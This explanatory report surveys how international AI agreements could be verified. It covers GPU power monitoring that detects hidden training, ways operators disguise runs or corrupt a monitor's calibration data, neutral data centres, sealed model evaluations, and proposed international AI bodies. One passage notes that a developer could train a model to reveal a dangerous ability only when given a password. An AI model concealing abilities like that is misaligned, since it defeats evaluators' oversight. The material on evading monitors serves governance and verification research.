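Once a site is on the list, its electricity use could help a verifier tell whether it is training a model or running a finished one for users. When many chips train a model together, they compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this about once a second. Running a finished model has no such steady rhythm.

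In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried to disguise training in four ways. The software caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, which mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary use. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power at each update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

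That approach needs examples of cheating to learn from. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded what permitted work looked like on an H200 GPU and used a monitor to flag anything different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

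Kimpson also tested how a dishonest operator might sabotage the monitor. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss the hidden run that most resembled permitted work, and the verifier got no warning that the monitor had stopped working. Somebody the verifier trusts must therefore watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor with training runs disguised in the most likely ways.

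Both experiments used one chip at a time, hosted by the same company, and Kimpson's model was tiny by frontier standards. A real verifier would more likely have a meter on the supply to a whole rack or building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. With at least two readings a second, its method detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight disguises, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step worked well. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, this disguise also required about two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

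This is more encouraging than earlier expectations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that an operator could fairly easily hide the jump in power at the start of a run by adding servers slowly. The rhythm of training seems harder to hide than the jump, but the evidence for a whole site still comes from a simulation.

The US-China rule also depends on how much computation took place, which is hard to infer from power draw. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate that even a perfect power meter could miss secret work equal to up to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the secret work might use a faster number format than the declared work. It fell to about 6% if the verifier could also re-run the declared work under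 tight restrictions.

It would also be hard to decide how to respond to an alarm. Suppose a body monitors 500 data centres, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any day, the daily rate in the simulation. It would get about 180 false alarms a year. If two sites were cheating, a single alarm would still almost certainly be false. Repeated alarms from one site would be much stronger evidence if the errors were random, but they may not be. The method also reacts to other computing with a similar rhythm, so a site that did such work every day could set it off every day. Kimpson's alarm is no easier to interpret, because it shows only that a chip did something undeclared, perhaps by mistake.

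Somebody has to decide which operators to question and when to send inspectors. Gargiulo and Kulp say the auditor should own the probe, and would need physical access and probably permanent staff on site. A current meter, unlike a computer, is at least simple enough for both sides to take apart and check for spying equipment.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin initiative's study, describe how a verifier could check the computation itself. The method works roughly like this:

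1. Equipment in the operator's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment to the data and code in use. This is a short string that works like a fingerprint. It reveals nothing about the data, but it will no longer match if anyone changes them.
2. The verifier keeps the fingerprints.
3. The operator later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have inspected and continue to monitor.
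4. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the fingerprints and runs the agreed tests on them. It might, for example, repeat part of the computation.
5. It reports only whether the operator complied, then deletes the data.

An American company could prove to China that a training run stayed under the limit without revealing the model. The method would largely resolve the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

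The fingerprints could come from the AI chips themselves. Some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets them run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the versions available in 2025. Alternatively, separate devices could record the traffic on the data centre's network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would fingerprint and timestamp everything entering or leaving a site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes extra processors that would issue receipts for the work a chip had done. Both papers present designs, without trial results like those that now exist for power monitoring.

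Harack and colleagues assumed that states would want to check even sensitive military computing and that developers could train models across many small sites. On those assumptions, they judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI weapons. A crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year, and wider coverage would take one to three years. Off-chip devices might take only months to develop, while new chip features would take several years to spread.

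The researchers who made these estimates also could not say for certain that a neutral data centre of this kind is possible. The estimates have little independent support, because the Oxford study and the six-layer scheme share an author, and some of the scheme's other authors worked on the power experiments.

The location of the neutral data centre also matters, because the host country could limit who and what enters the building, and could seize it in a crisis. Harack and colleagues suggest a country not closely aligned with either side, or several centres in different countries. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the machines on its own authority. That would protect its secrets but let either side halt the checks whenever it disliked the likely result.

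Supply is harder to share because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese inspectors would have to trust some of Nvidia's work, and American inspectors some of Huawei's. The chipmaker also normally decides which basic software a chip will accept, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that power to a verifier. The supply of monitoring devices is easier to share because they can use older types of chip, which the two sides could make together.

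Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss joint development in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors that appeared on 24 November. They sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the labels, inspections would count as oversight, fingerprints as proof, and monitored data centres as infrastructure. They treat the three as complementary, say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and call for more testing and for talks with governments and industry. The paper reports no new device, but it is a sign that specialists from both countries can at least agree on what needs building.

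### Secret tests of secret models

Confidential computing can also protect an evaluation. The developer loads an encrypted model, the tester loads encrypted questions, and both parties read the program that will combine the two before it runs. The chip then runs only that program and releases only the agreed result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes software for using private data without exposing it. Secret testing has therefore been tried more in practice than the neutral data centre.

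A tester could abuse the secrecy. Harack and colleagues give the example of questions revealing whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which would tell the tester how to hide from it. The developer will therefore want somebody to check the questions, and the tester will want to know who is checking them. The study suggests using public tests to check private ones, or using assessors from neutral countries, but does not solve the problem.

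Secret testing also does not improve the test. The 9.4-point gap between the American and British institutes' scores in 2024 came from differences in their methods, so a sealed data centre would not have closed it.

Hidden abilities would remain a problem too. A developer might train a model to reveal a dangerous ability only when given a password, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would notice. Their scheme also can't, by itself, verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, as many AI agents do.

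These methods are much more useful for checking a limit on computing than for evaluation, because the number of operations in a training run is a definite quantity. In evaluation, they would mainly confirm that the agreed test ran on the model the company released, but they can't show that a model which passed is safe.

### What stays in someone's hands

The argument that technology makes it unimportant who runs a verification body is strongest for the neutral data centre. Both sides inspect the equipment, read the code and receive the same result. The operator being verified keeps control of its own machines, and the centre's staff are more like caretakers than judges. A spy among them would also find much less to steal, which would help a secretariat answer one of the main objections to it.

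In the two large studies, Baker and colleagues exclude the question of which organisation should be in charge, and Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. The table shows what each method would still leave to people.

| Method | Progress so far | Who supplies the equipment | Who controls access | Who interprets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
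| Declarations and searches | Long nuclear record; AI versions mostly on paper | States with satellites; chip sellers with sales records | Governments and site owners | Analysts comparing several sources |
| Power monitoring | Measured on single chips; simulated for whole sites | The verifier, with meters both sides can inspect | The site owner and its government | Inspectors, after each alarm |
| Neutral data centre | Design only; feasibility uncertain | Chipmakers, then joint inspection | Both sides and the host country | Software in clear cases; people in disputes |
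| Secret tests | A pilot by Britain's institute | Makers of chips with confidential computing | The developer, which can refuse a test | Whoever chose the test and the threshold |

Suppose a power monitor at a Chinese data centre raises an alarm three days running, and the operator says it was running climate simulations. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. An American official in charge might want a shutdown within days, while a secretariat might send a letter. Both would be responding to the same alarm, and the power readings don't show which response is right.

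Sharing the readings would still make bias easier to spot. If every member received them at once, as signatories of the test-ban treaty receive seismic data, an American official who reacted to Chinese alarms and ignored similar American ones would have to explain why. Technology could therefore make the choice of operator matter much less for establishing facts, though it would matter nearly as much as before for deciding what to do about them.

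For disputes that software can't settle, Harack and colleagues imagine human assessors inside the neutral centre, who would see some of the secret data and report a single yes or no. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might afterwards be banned from working for any government or leading AI company. In the most sensitive cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. A body would have to recruit people who understand frontier AI, are trusted by both sides, and would accept those terms. A single government would struggle to find them among its own citizens, since the other side would doubt their loyalty.

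Some designs go further and require chips to have a digital licence from outsiders to run at all. If five parties hold keys and a licence needs all five, each has a veto, and an attack on one site could stop every licence. If any three are enough, a majority can shut down a member's data centres against its will. The choice resembles that between the inspection voting rules of the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, except that the hardware would enforce the decision immediately.

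Mutual inspection also works only between parties that can take a device apart and understand it. The United States and China could each send engineers to examine the same meter or network tap. Kenya could receive the same fingerprints and test results, but it would probably have to trust someone else's assurance that the equipment was sound. For such a country, who runs the body matters about as much with the technology as without it.

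## Written designs for AI bodies

A country that can't check the monitoring equipment itself will want to know who is vouching for it, and researchers have answered this in some detail in several designs for AI bodies. Governments have not set up any of these bodies, so the designs are weak evidence of how one would perform. They are good evidence of which questions the designers could settle, and voting rules were often not among them. *International AI Institutions* listed the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open question, and several of the designs also leave it open.

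### Certifying governments or inspecting companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would license developers, and the organisation would check that each country had put agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. In the version they sketch, training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would need a licence, as would the companies behind them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Regulators would deal with the companies and their confidential information, and would show the organisation how they regulate.

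A country that failed certification would lose trade. Members would refuse products whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell it chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that each member would have to write them into its own law. Governments tend to leave punishing a rule-breaker to each other because it takes political effort, but here a member would need that effort to avoid imposing the punishment. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could break down if one very large market left. They support it with a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties fail to produce their intended effects but that those tied to trade or finance do better.

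The board would reserve places for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's does, and would also include other countries, technical experts and civil society. The board could elect staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. The authors leave open whether the organisation should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership, because they think the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear energy. They do not name a source of funds in their chapter on governance.

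Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them, which would spare them the cost of a full regulator. Trager and colleagues support this idea by quoting Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA before he led the UN inspectors in Iraq. Blix compared the agency to a firm that inspects lifts, and doubted that people would trust a sign saying "the owner of the house has inspected it". The same objection applies to American developers, the companies that matter most, because under the design an American regulator would inspect them.

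The authors say certification would test whether regulation works in practice, as the Financial Action Task Force does. A register of chips could show whether a country's account of its industry was plausible, and leading states could run their own checks on foreign regulators, as the FAA does. The authors chose national regulators because they expect international inspectors inside the leading companies to spread secrets. Even setting standards may require some of those secrets. If a new algorithm made training ten times more efficient, for example, a limit on operations would be out of date, but the company that found it would not want to tell anyone. The organisation could copy the IAEA's rules for handling intelligence, or accept a standard from a government without hearing the technical reasons. The authors concede that neither would fully solve the problem. Two of the twelve authors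 worked for Microsoft, which would have been subject to any inspections.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an agency that would eventually inspect companies and computing sites itself. It would grow in five phases:

1. National AI institutes test the leading models.
2. The institutes build up their network, with secure ways to share data and some division of specialist work.
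3. Governments use the international AI summits to turn the institutes' methods into common standards.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by checking that companies have published what they promised, and later by remote cryptographic checks.
5. Inspectors try out visits to data centres, perhaps looking only at randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering.

Judging by the network's record, the institutes have completed the first phase and governments are partway through the second and third. The eight agreed points on good practice are a start but far from enforceable standards. Belfield does not specify the agency's voting rule, budget or location, or say when staff would answer to the agency instead of their own governments, which is when the network of national institutes would become a multilateral secretariat.

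Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would penalize noncompliance by exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. Belfield thinks a register of chips could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long after leaving.

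Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the institutes' tests will supply the missing evidence, and that disagreement is a reason to begin with testing. Critics also say that inspectors can't count software, to which Belfield replies that training needs huge and visible equipment. This reply depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case.

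Belfield expects an agency of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at existing chip controls, and fear of espionage. Such an agency could not inspect developers in China, America's main rival. The chip agreement would also divide the world into countries that are allowed to have the best chips and countries that are not. Belfield argues that American export controls already did this in 2024, and that the agreement would at least give an excluded country a way to regain access.

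### Clubs built around American chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their control over the chip supply to start a club that most countries could later join. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keeping dangerous capabilities from non-members. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced chips and models.

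O'Keefe doubts that governments will soon trust an international body to regulate their AI companies directly. A central organisation would therefore publish standards that its members negotiate, and each member would apply them at home. To check compliance, the organisation's experts would carry out inspections or evaluations, members would assess each other, and the most influential members would use their own intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy.

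The text has no voting rule, but it calls for procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two American models illustrates why allies would want those procedures in writing. O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, leaves open how to fund the organisation and whether to admit China. He warns that the organisation would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and remained outside.

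A sympathetic review, JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, asks what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology with countries that might give nothing back or even use it against America. O'Keefe had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that sharing would compete with China's offers of technology and compensate members for accepting restrictions. Sharing could also take forms that a departing member can't keep, such as subsidised use of a model whose weights are not transferred. The review also warns that excluded countries may form a rival bloc. It recommends choosing members for their potential to become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded, which would seem to favour admitting China.

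Under other proposals, the club would build frontier AI as well as regulate it. Belfield outlines a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the large Western companies would pool money and chips for one giant project. The plan is modelled mainly on the F-35 fighter programme, which placed partner countries in three tiers by contribution and became notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely American one on seven criteria. The partnership ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements and are not based on measurements.

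The research group Forethought prefers the satellite consortium Intelsat as a model. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat benefited both the United States, which could have gone ahead alone, and its allies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically valuable mental work as well as the most capable people. The report acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites did. It adds that the United States depends more on its allies this time, because they make essential parts of the chip supply chain. That should let the allies ask for better terms than Intelsat's first members got.

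Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a draft treaty for such a project, offered as work in progress. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would fund the project as investors and share the profits. Nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. Non-member countries that kept to the same limit would be "in good standing" and receive a share of the profits, while the rest would lose all trade related to AI.

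The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be allocated by share, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including enforcement, would need two thirds of the votes. The proposal's summary also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders (at least six of the nine), but the draft treaty does not include this requirement.

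The omission could matter a great deal, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only votes that can be cast, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%, just enough to take every major decision by itself. The allies' only remaining formal protection would be the summary's rule about founders.

The draft also includes physical protections. Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for its data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that no single government could take the model for itself.

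Bringing in more countries could help the technology spread. A reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests limiting membership, requiring strong security from contractors, and sharing less technical information than Intelsat did. It adds that members with a stake in a common project would have less reason to build their own. The project would also have a conflict of interest, which gets less attention. The project would be racing to build the most powerful AI while deciding whether anyone else may train a competing model, and the draft does not provide for an independent body to review those decisions.

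### A council of two and some neutral inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead together. Its authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their agreement would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had a similar aim and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

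In the agreement Scher and colleagues describe, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. They say a small council can change the rules quickly and reflects who holds power. Other states could join the council later if they had enough influence over AI development. The two leading powers would also continue to gather their own evidence, because neither would accept the other's word or, presumably, rely entirely on the technical body.

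The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place outside a monitored facility. If each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size is therefore not much of a threat, at least with today's algorithms.

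However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 240 times as many today. They would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Even so, ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, so this restriction is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

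The designs differ widely on how much training should trigger controls. GPT-4, a model from 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ operations to train, by Belfield's figure. A new run of that size would need a licence under the certification scheme and would be illegal under the US-Chinese agreement. It would fall below the 10²⁶ operations that Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and the Intelsat-style project would not require notice of it.

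Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was ready to sign in 2025, but they argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough once leaders understood it, and that states could begin with transparency measures and build up. They respond to the objection that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments by arguing that a race to superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it, which they consider worse. They also acknowledge that the agreement would require the United States to give up, among other things, its lead in AI and perhaps some sensitive information.

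A third country could supply inspectors that both powers find tolerable. A Lowy Institute article proposes Australia, on the grounds that a country without frontier developers has none to favour and no programme of its own that could benefit from rivals' secrets. Australia has an office for nuclear and chemical verification and a new AI institute, but nothing connects the two, and the institute has no explicit mandate for verification. The article also proposes a joint research programme and voluntary trials of monitoring equipment in some of Australia's 160 data centres.

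This proposal is about who supplies skills, so it could fit inside almost any of the other designs. A country without frontier developers may also lack people who understand frontier models. Its inspectors might be good at checking power meters and chip inventories but much worse at evaluating models. The article's example, a cap on training computation, avoids that weakness. The article addresses Australia's alliance with the United States only by saying that Australia would be a credible contributor to a multilateral body, a more modest role than running one.

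| Design | Who sets the rules? | Who does the testing? | Who pays? | Who sees the results? | Who acts on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | The organisation, with national regulators | Companies or outside testers, under national regulators | No source named | National regulators; the organisation sees how they regulate | Members, through trade bans |
| Agency grown from the institutes | Institutes and summits, later the agency | National institutes, later the agency's inspectors too | Not stated | Institutes and their partners, with some results public | Countries that export chips |
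| Chips for Peace | Members, by negotiation | National regulators, with checks by central experts and other members | Left open | Not stated | Members, through expulsion and loss of chips |
| Intelsat-style project | Members, by weighted vote | Not stated for runs outside the project | Members, as investors | Not stated | Members, by two-thirds vote |
| US-Chinese council | The council | Inspectors, with separate American and Chinese checks | National agencies do much of the searching | The United States and China, which also gather their own evidence | Members, from diplomacy up to disrupting a project |

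### A secretariat for the summits

The third of Belfield's phases relies on a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The series had no permanent staff, and each host organised its own summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make this arrangement more stable. The memo is about meetings, but a secretariat that tracked what companies and governments had promised would already be doing a simple kind of verification.

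With light coordination, the host does nearly everything, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts. The host can respond to events, but records go missing and the quality varies. A formal secretariat has its own staff and money and the best institutional memory, but creating one takes long negotiations. It is also subject to the politics of wherever it is based. If it were housed at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, China would have reason to distrust it, since China is not a member.

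Velasco and colleagues recommend a hybrid, with a small core team that stays from one summit to the next and a larger team that each host appoints. It would need continuing funds, but could grow as members found more for it to do. Hosting would rotate between regions. Countries in the next region would bid, and the group would choose the host two years ahead. A government would therefore pay most of the staff only for its own summit, which would limit the main risk of a hosted secretariat.

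The group that chooses would consist of the leading AI countries. The memo suggests 15 countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union, and possibly the large developers as observers. Kenya, which belongs to the testing network, is not on the list. The memo anticipates complaints about exclusivity and offers other countries a second track on AI in the public interest, along with regular contact with the UN. The second track would not decide anything about advanced AI, so the offer may not satisfy a country that wants a say over risks it shares.

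The memo has about 30 authors, but authorship did not imply agreement with every recommendation, so its support is less broad than that number suggests. Trager and Belfield were among them, as was Ranjit Lall, who also worked on the certification proposal. Where these texts agree, it is partly because they share authors.

### One suspected breach under three designs

Suppose a country has accepted a limit on training, and satellite images and chip sales records suggest that one of its data centres ran 400,000 advanced chips for 100 days. If all the chips were training a single model, each at 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run used about 1.4×10²⁷ operations, which is over the limit in all three designs considered here. The government replies that the site was mostly running finished models for customers.

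Under the certification scheme, the organisation would ask the country's regulator for the licence and the records. It could not enter the data centre on its own authority, because in the basic design it inspects companies only when their government asks. If the regulator produced convincing paperwork, the case might end there. The government could also put the site outside the scheme by declaring it military, because the proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI.

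If the organisation withdrew certification, the trade bans would follow under laws the members had already passed. This is the scheme's best feature, since nobody would have to organise sanctions. But to avoid the bans, countries that relied on the suspect's products would press the organisation to give the regulator more time. The proposal's account of enforcement sets no deadline for deciding whether to withdraw certification and no standard of proof.

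The Intelsat-style project would have difficulty establishing whether the run broke its limit of 10²⁷. If the chips had spent only 60 of the 100 days on training, the run would have stayed within the limit, at about 0.8×10²⁷. Someone would have to inspect the site's records to find out how long the chips spent on training. Forethought's draft requires countries to have "verifiably" kept to the limit but does not say who verifies this or what access they have. In practice, the members would probably rely on American intelligence.

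They would then have to vote on whether the country was still in good standing, a major decision that needs two-thirds of the vote. With every share voting, the United States and the other eight founders have 67% between them, so a single reluctant founder could defeat the motion if later members and outsiders did not support it. If the suspect were the United States, the motion could not pass without American support, because everyone else together has 48%. The founders could still use their kill switches, but those work only on the project's own data centres, so a separate American site would keep running.

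The facts would be easiest to establish under the US-Chinese agreement. A site of this size would pass 10²⁴ operations in less than two hours, so it would hardly matter whether it had trained for 60 days or 100. Inspectors would already have access to the chips if the site was on the register. If it wasn't, keeping the chips there would itself be a violation, and members could demand a challenge inspection. Using inspectors from a country such as Australia might make the finding harder to dismiss as American or Chinese spying.

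A small country caught this way would face pressure from both powers at once. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and allow members to go as far as disrupting the project. Members could still respond too slowly, because the agreement leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly broke the rules might not need long to build something dangerous, and they rely on good verification and political will to stop it in time.

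The process would be much more likely to stall if the data centre were in the United States or China. A council of two can't rule against one of its members without that member's consent, unless the rules give somebody else the deciding vote. The other power could impose sanctions by itself, but it would be acting against a nuclear-armed rival on evidence that the rival disputed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could also abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence first.

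## What governments, companies and publics say they would accept

None of these designs can work unless governments agree to it, and in the second half of 2026 many leaders said publicly what they might agree to. Their statements are weak evidence of what they would do, because a prime minister can support an international inspectorate just by signing a document. The harder decisions come later, when inspectors ask to see a secret model or the body sends its first bill.

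On 2 September 2026 the members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text on emerging technologies. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the text calls on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Yet on 21 September the leaders of three G20 members, Australia, Canada and Germany, signed an appeal to explore creating an international institution for AI.

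A government can sign both without strictly contradicting itself. The principles are not binding, and the wording quoted in MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* recommends existing rules for each sector only "where appropriate". A testing body also might not count as a regulator. But these three governments would look like opponents of a new body to someone who read only the first text, and like supporters to someone who read only the second.

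The G20's leaders have not yet formally adopted the principles. They meet on 14 and 15 December at a Florida golf resort owned by President Trump's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the second text on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It says governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution,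 able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The Call is cautiously worded, and "explore" does not commit anyone to creating anything. An institution that "enables" verification might send its own inspectors, or it might only provide methods and a meeting place for governments that do the checking themselves. The Call does not say who would run the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the Call sets no thresholds and creates no compulsory testing regime.

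Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Support reached well beyond Europe, with Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among the countries represented. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, endorsed the proposal for an institution the same day (Asianet Newsable (2026)).

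The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. Neither were Italy and Poland, according to DCNews, citing Politico. Only five of the ten members of the network of AI institutes were represented: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. Britain and the United States, two of the absent members, have done much of the testing of unreleased models.

The leading developers are American and Chinese, so most signatories were asking for access to other countries' companies. None of the three demands requires a signatory to open its own computing sites to inspectors. Supporting inspection therefore takes few concessions from a country with little to inspect, though this doesn't make the signatures insincere.

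Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. DCNews takes this as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN. Støre also compared the institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). But he told Politico that he would be glad if the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 took up the subject, because those groups are more focused than the UN.

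The two initiators would therefore accept quite different kinds of organisation. The G7 and G20 have no permanent secretariat, so a body that grew out of either would probably begin with borrowed staff or a small office hosted by one member. The United States might find that easier to accept, but Kenya and Singapore, which signed a text addressed to all UN members, belong to neither group.

Some critics think any such institution would come too late. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against computer attacks, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. The IAEA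 took fifteen years to reach a model agreement, which gives his point about time some support. But his alternative depends on two powers enforcing their own laws against companies they want to see succeed, and it leaves every other country relying on them.

### What companies have offered

The Call for Control set out what companies should do, but none of its 22 signatories was a company. On 9 November, after a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, French President Emmanuel Macron brought several companies into a second declaration, the "Paris Call". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes it as the first such declaration to include commitments from AI companies.

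Under the Paris Call, developers promise to publish known risks, have ways of shutting models down, and make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. Governments, developers and researchers will work out a common evaluation framework, drawing on the existing network of institutes. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

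Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the companies that signed. Only six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had already signed the Call for Control, so the meeting added much more corporate than government support. Britain's and Japan's leaders and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but their governments did not sign.

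The Paris Call leans towards having national institutes do the work. It relies on their network and promises only to study a new mechanism for international cooperation. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, pointed to her country's institute and stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports both positions and notes that the French announcement set no timetable or sanctions.

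If companies promise to admit "qualified" evaluators, someone must still decide who qualifies. If each company decides for itself, it could accept Britain's institute, reject a UN team and still keep the promise. The Paris Call is therefore better evidence that developers accept outside testing than that they accept any particular tester.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that outside evaluators first work inside the companies, that democracies then coordinate with each other, and that agreement with rivals come last. This sequence resembles Belfield's plan, in which testing comes before inspection, and it would let evaluators learn the work with willing hosts before trying it with an unwilling one. It could also settle who runs the system before China has any say. If American and British staff wrote the procedures in the first two steps, China would have reason to see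 the third as an invitation to join an inspectorate run by others.

Other executives are less keen on public oversight. At the G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave companies responsible for safety. Under that approach, an international body would investigate accidents but would not test models before release.

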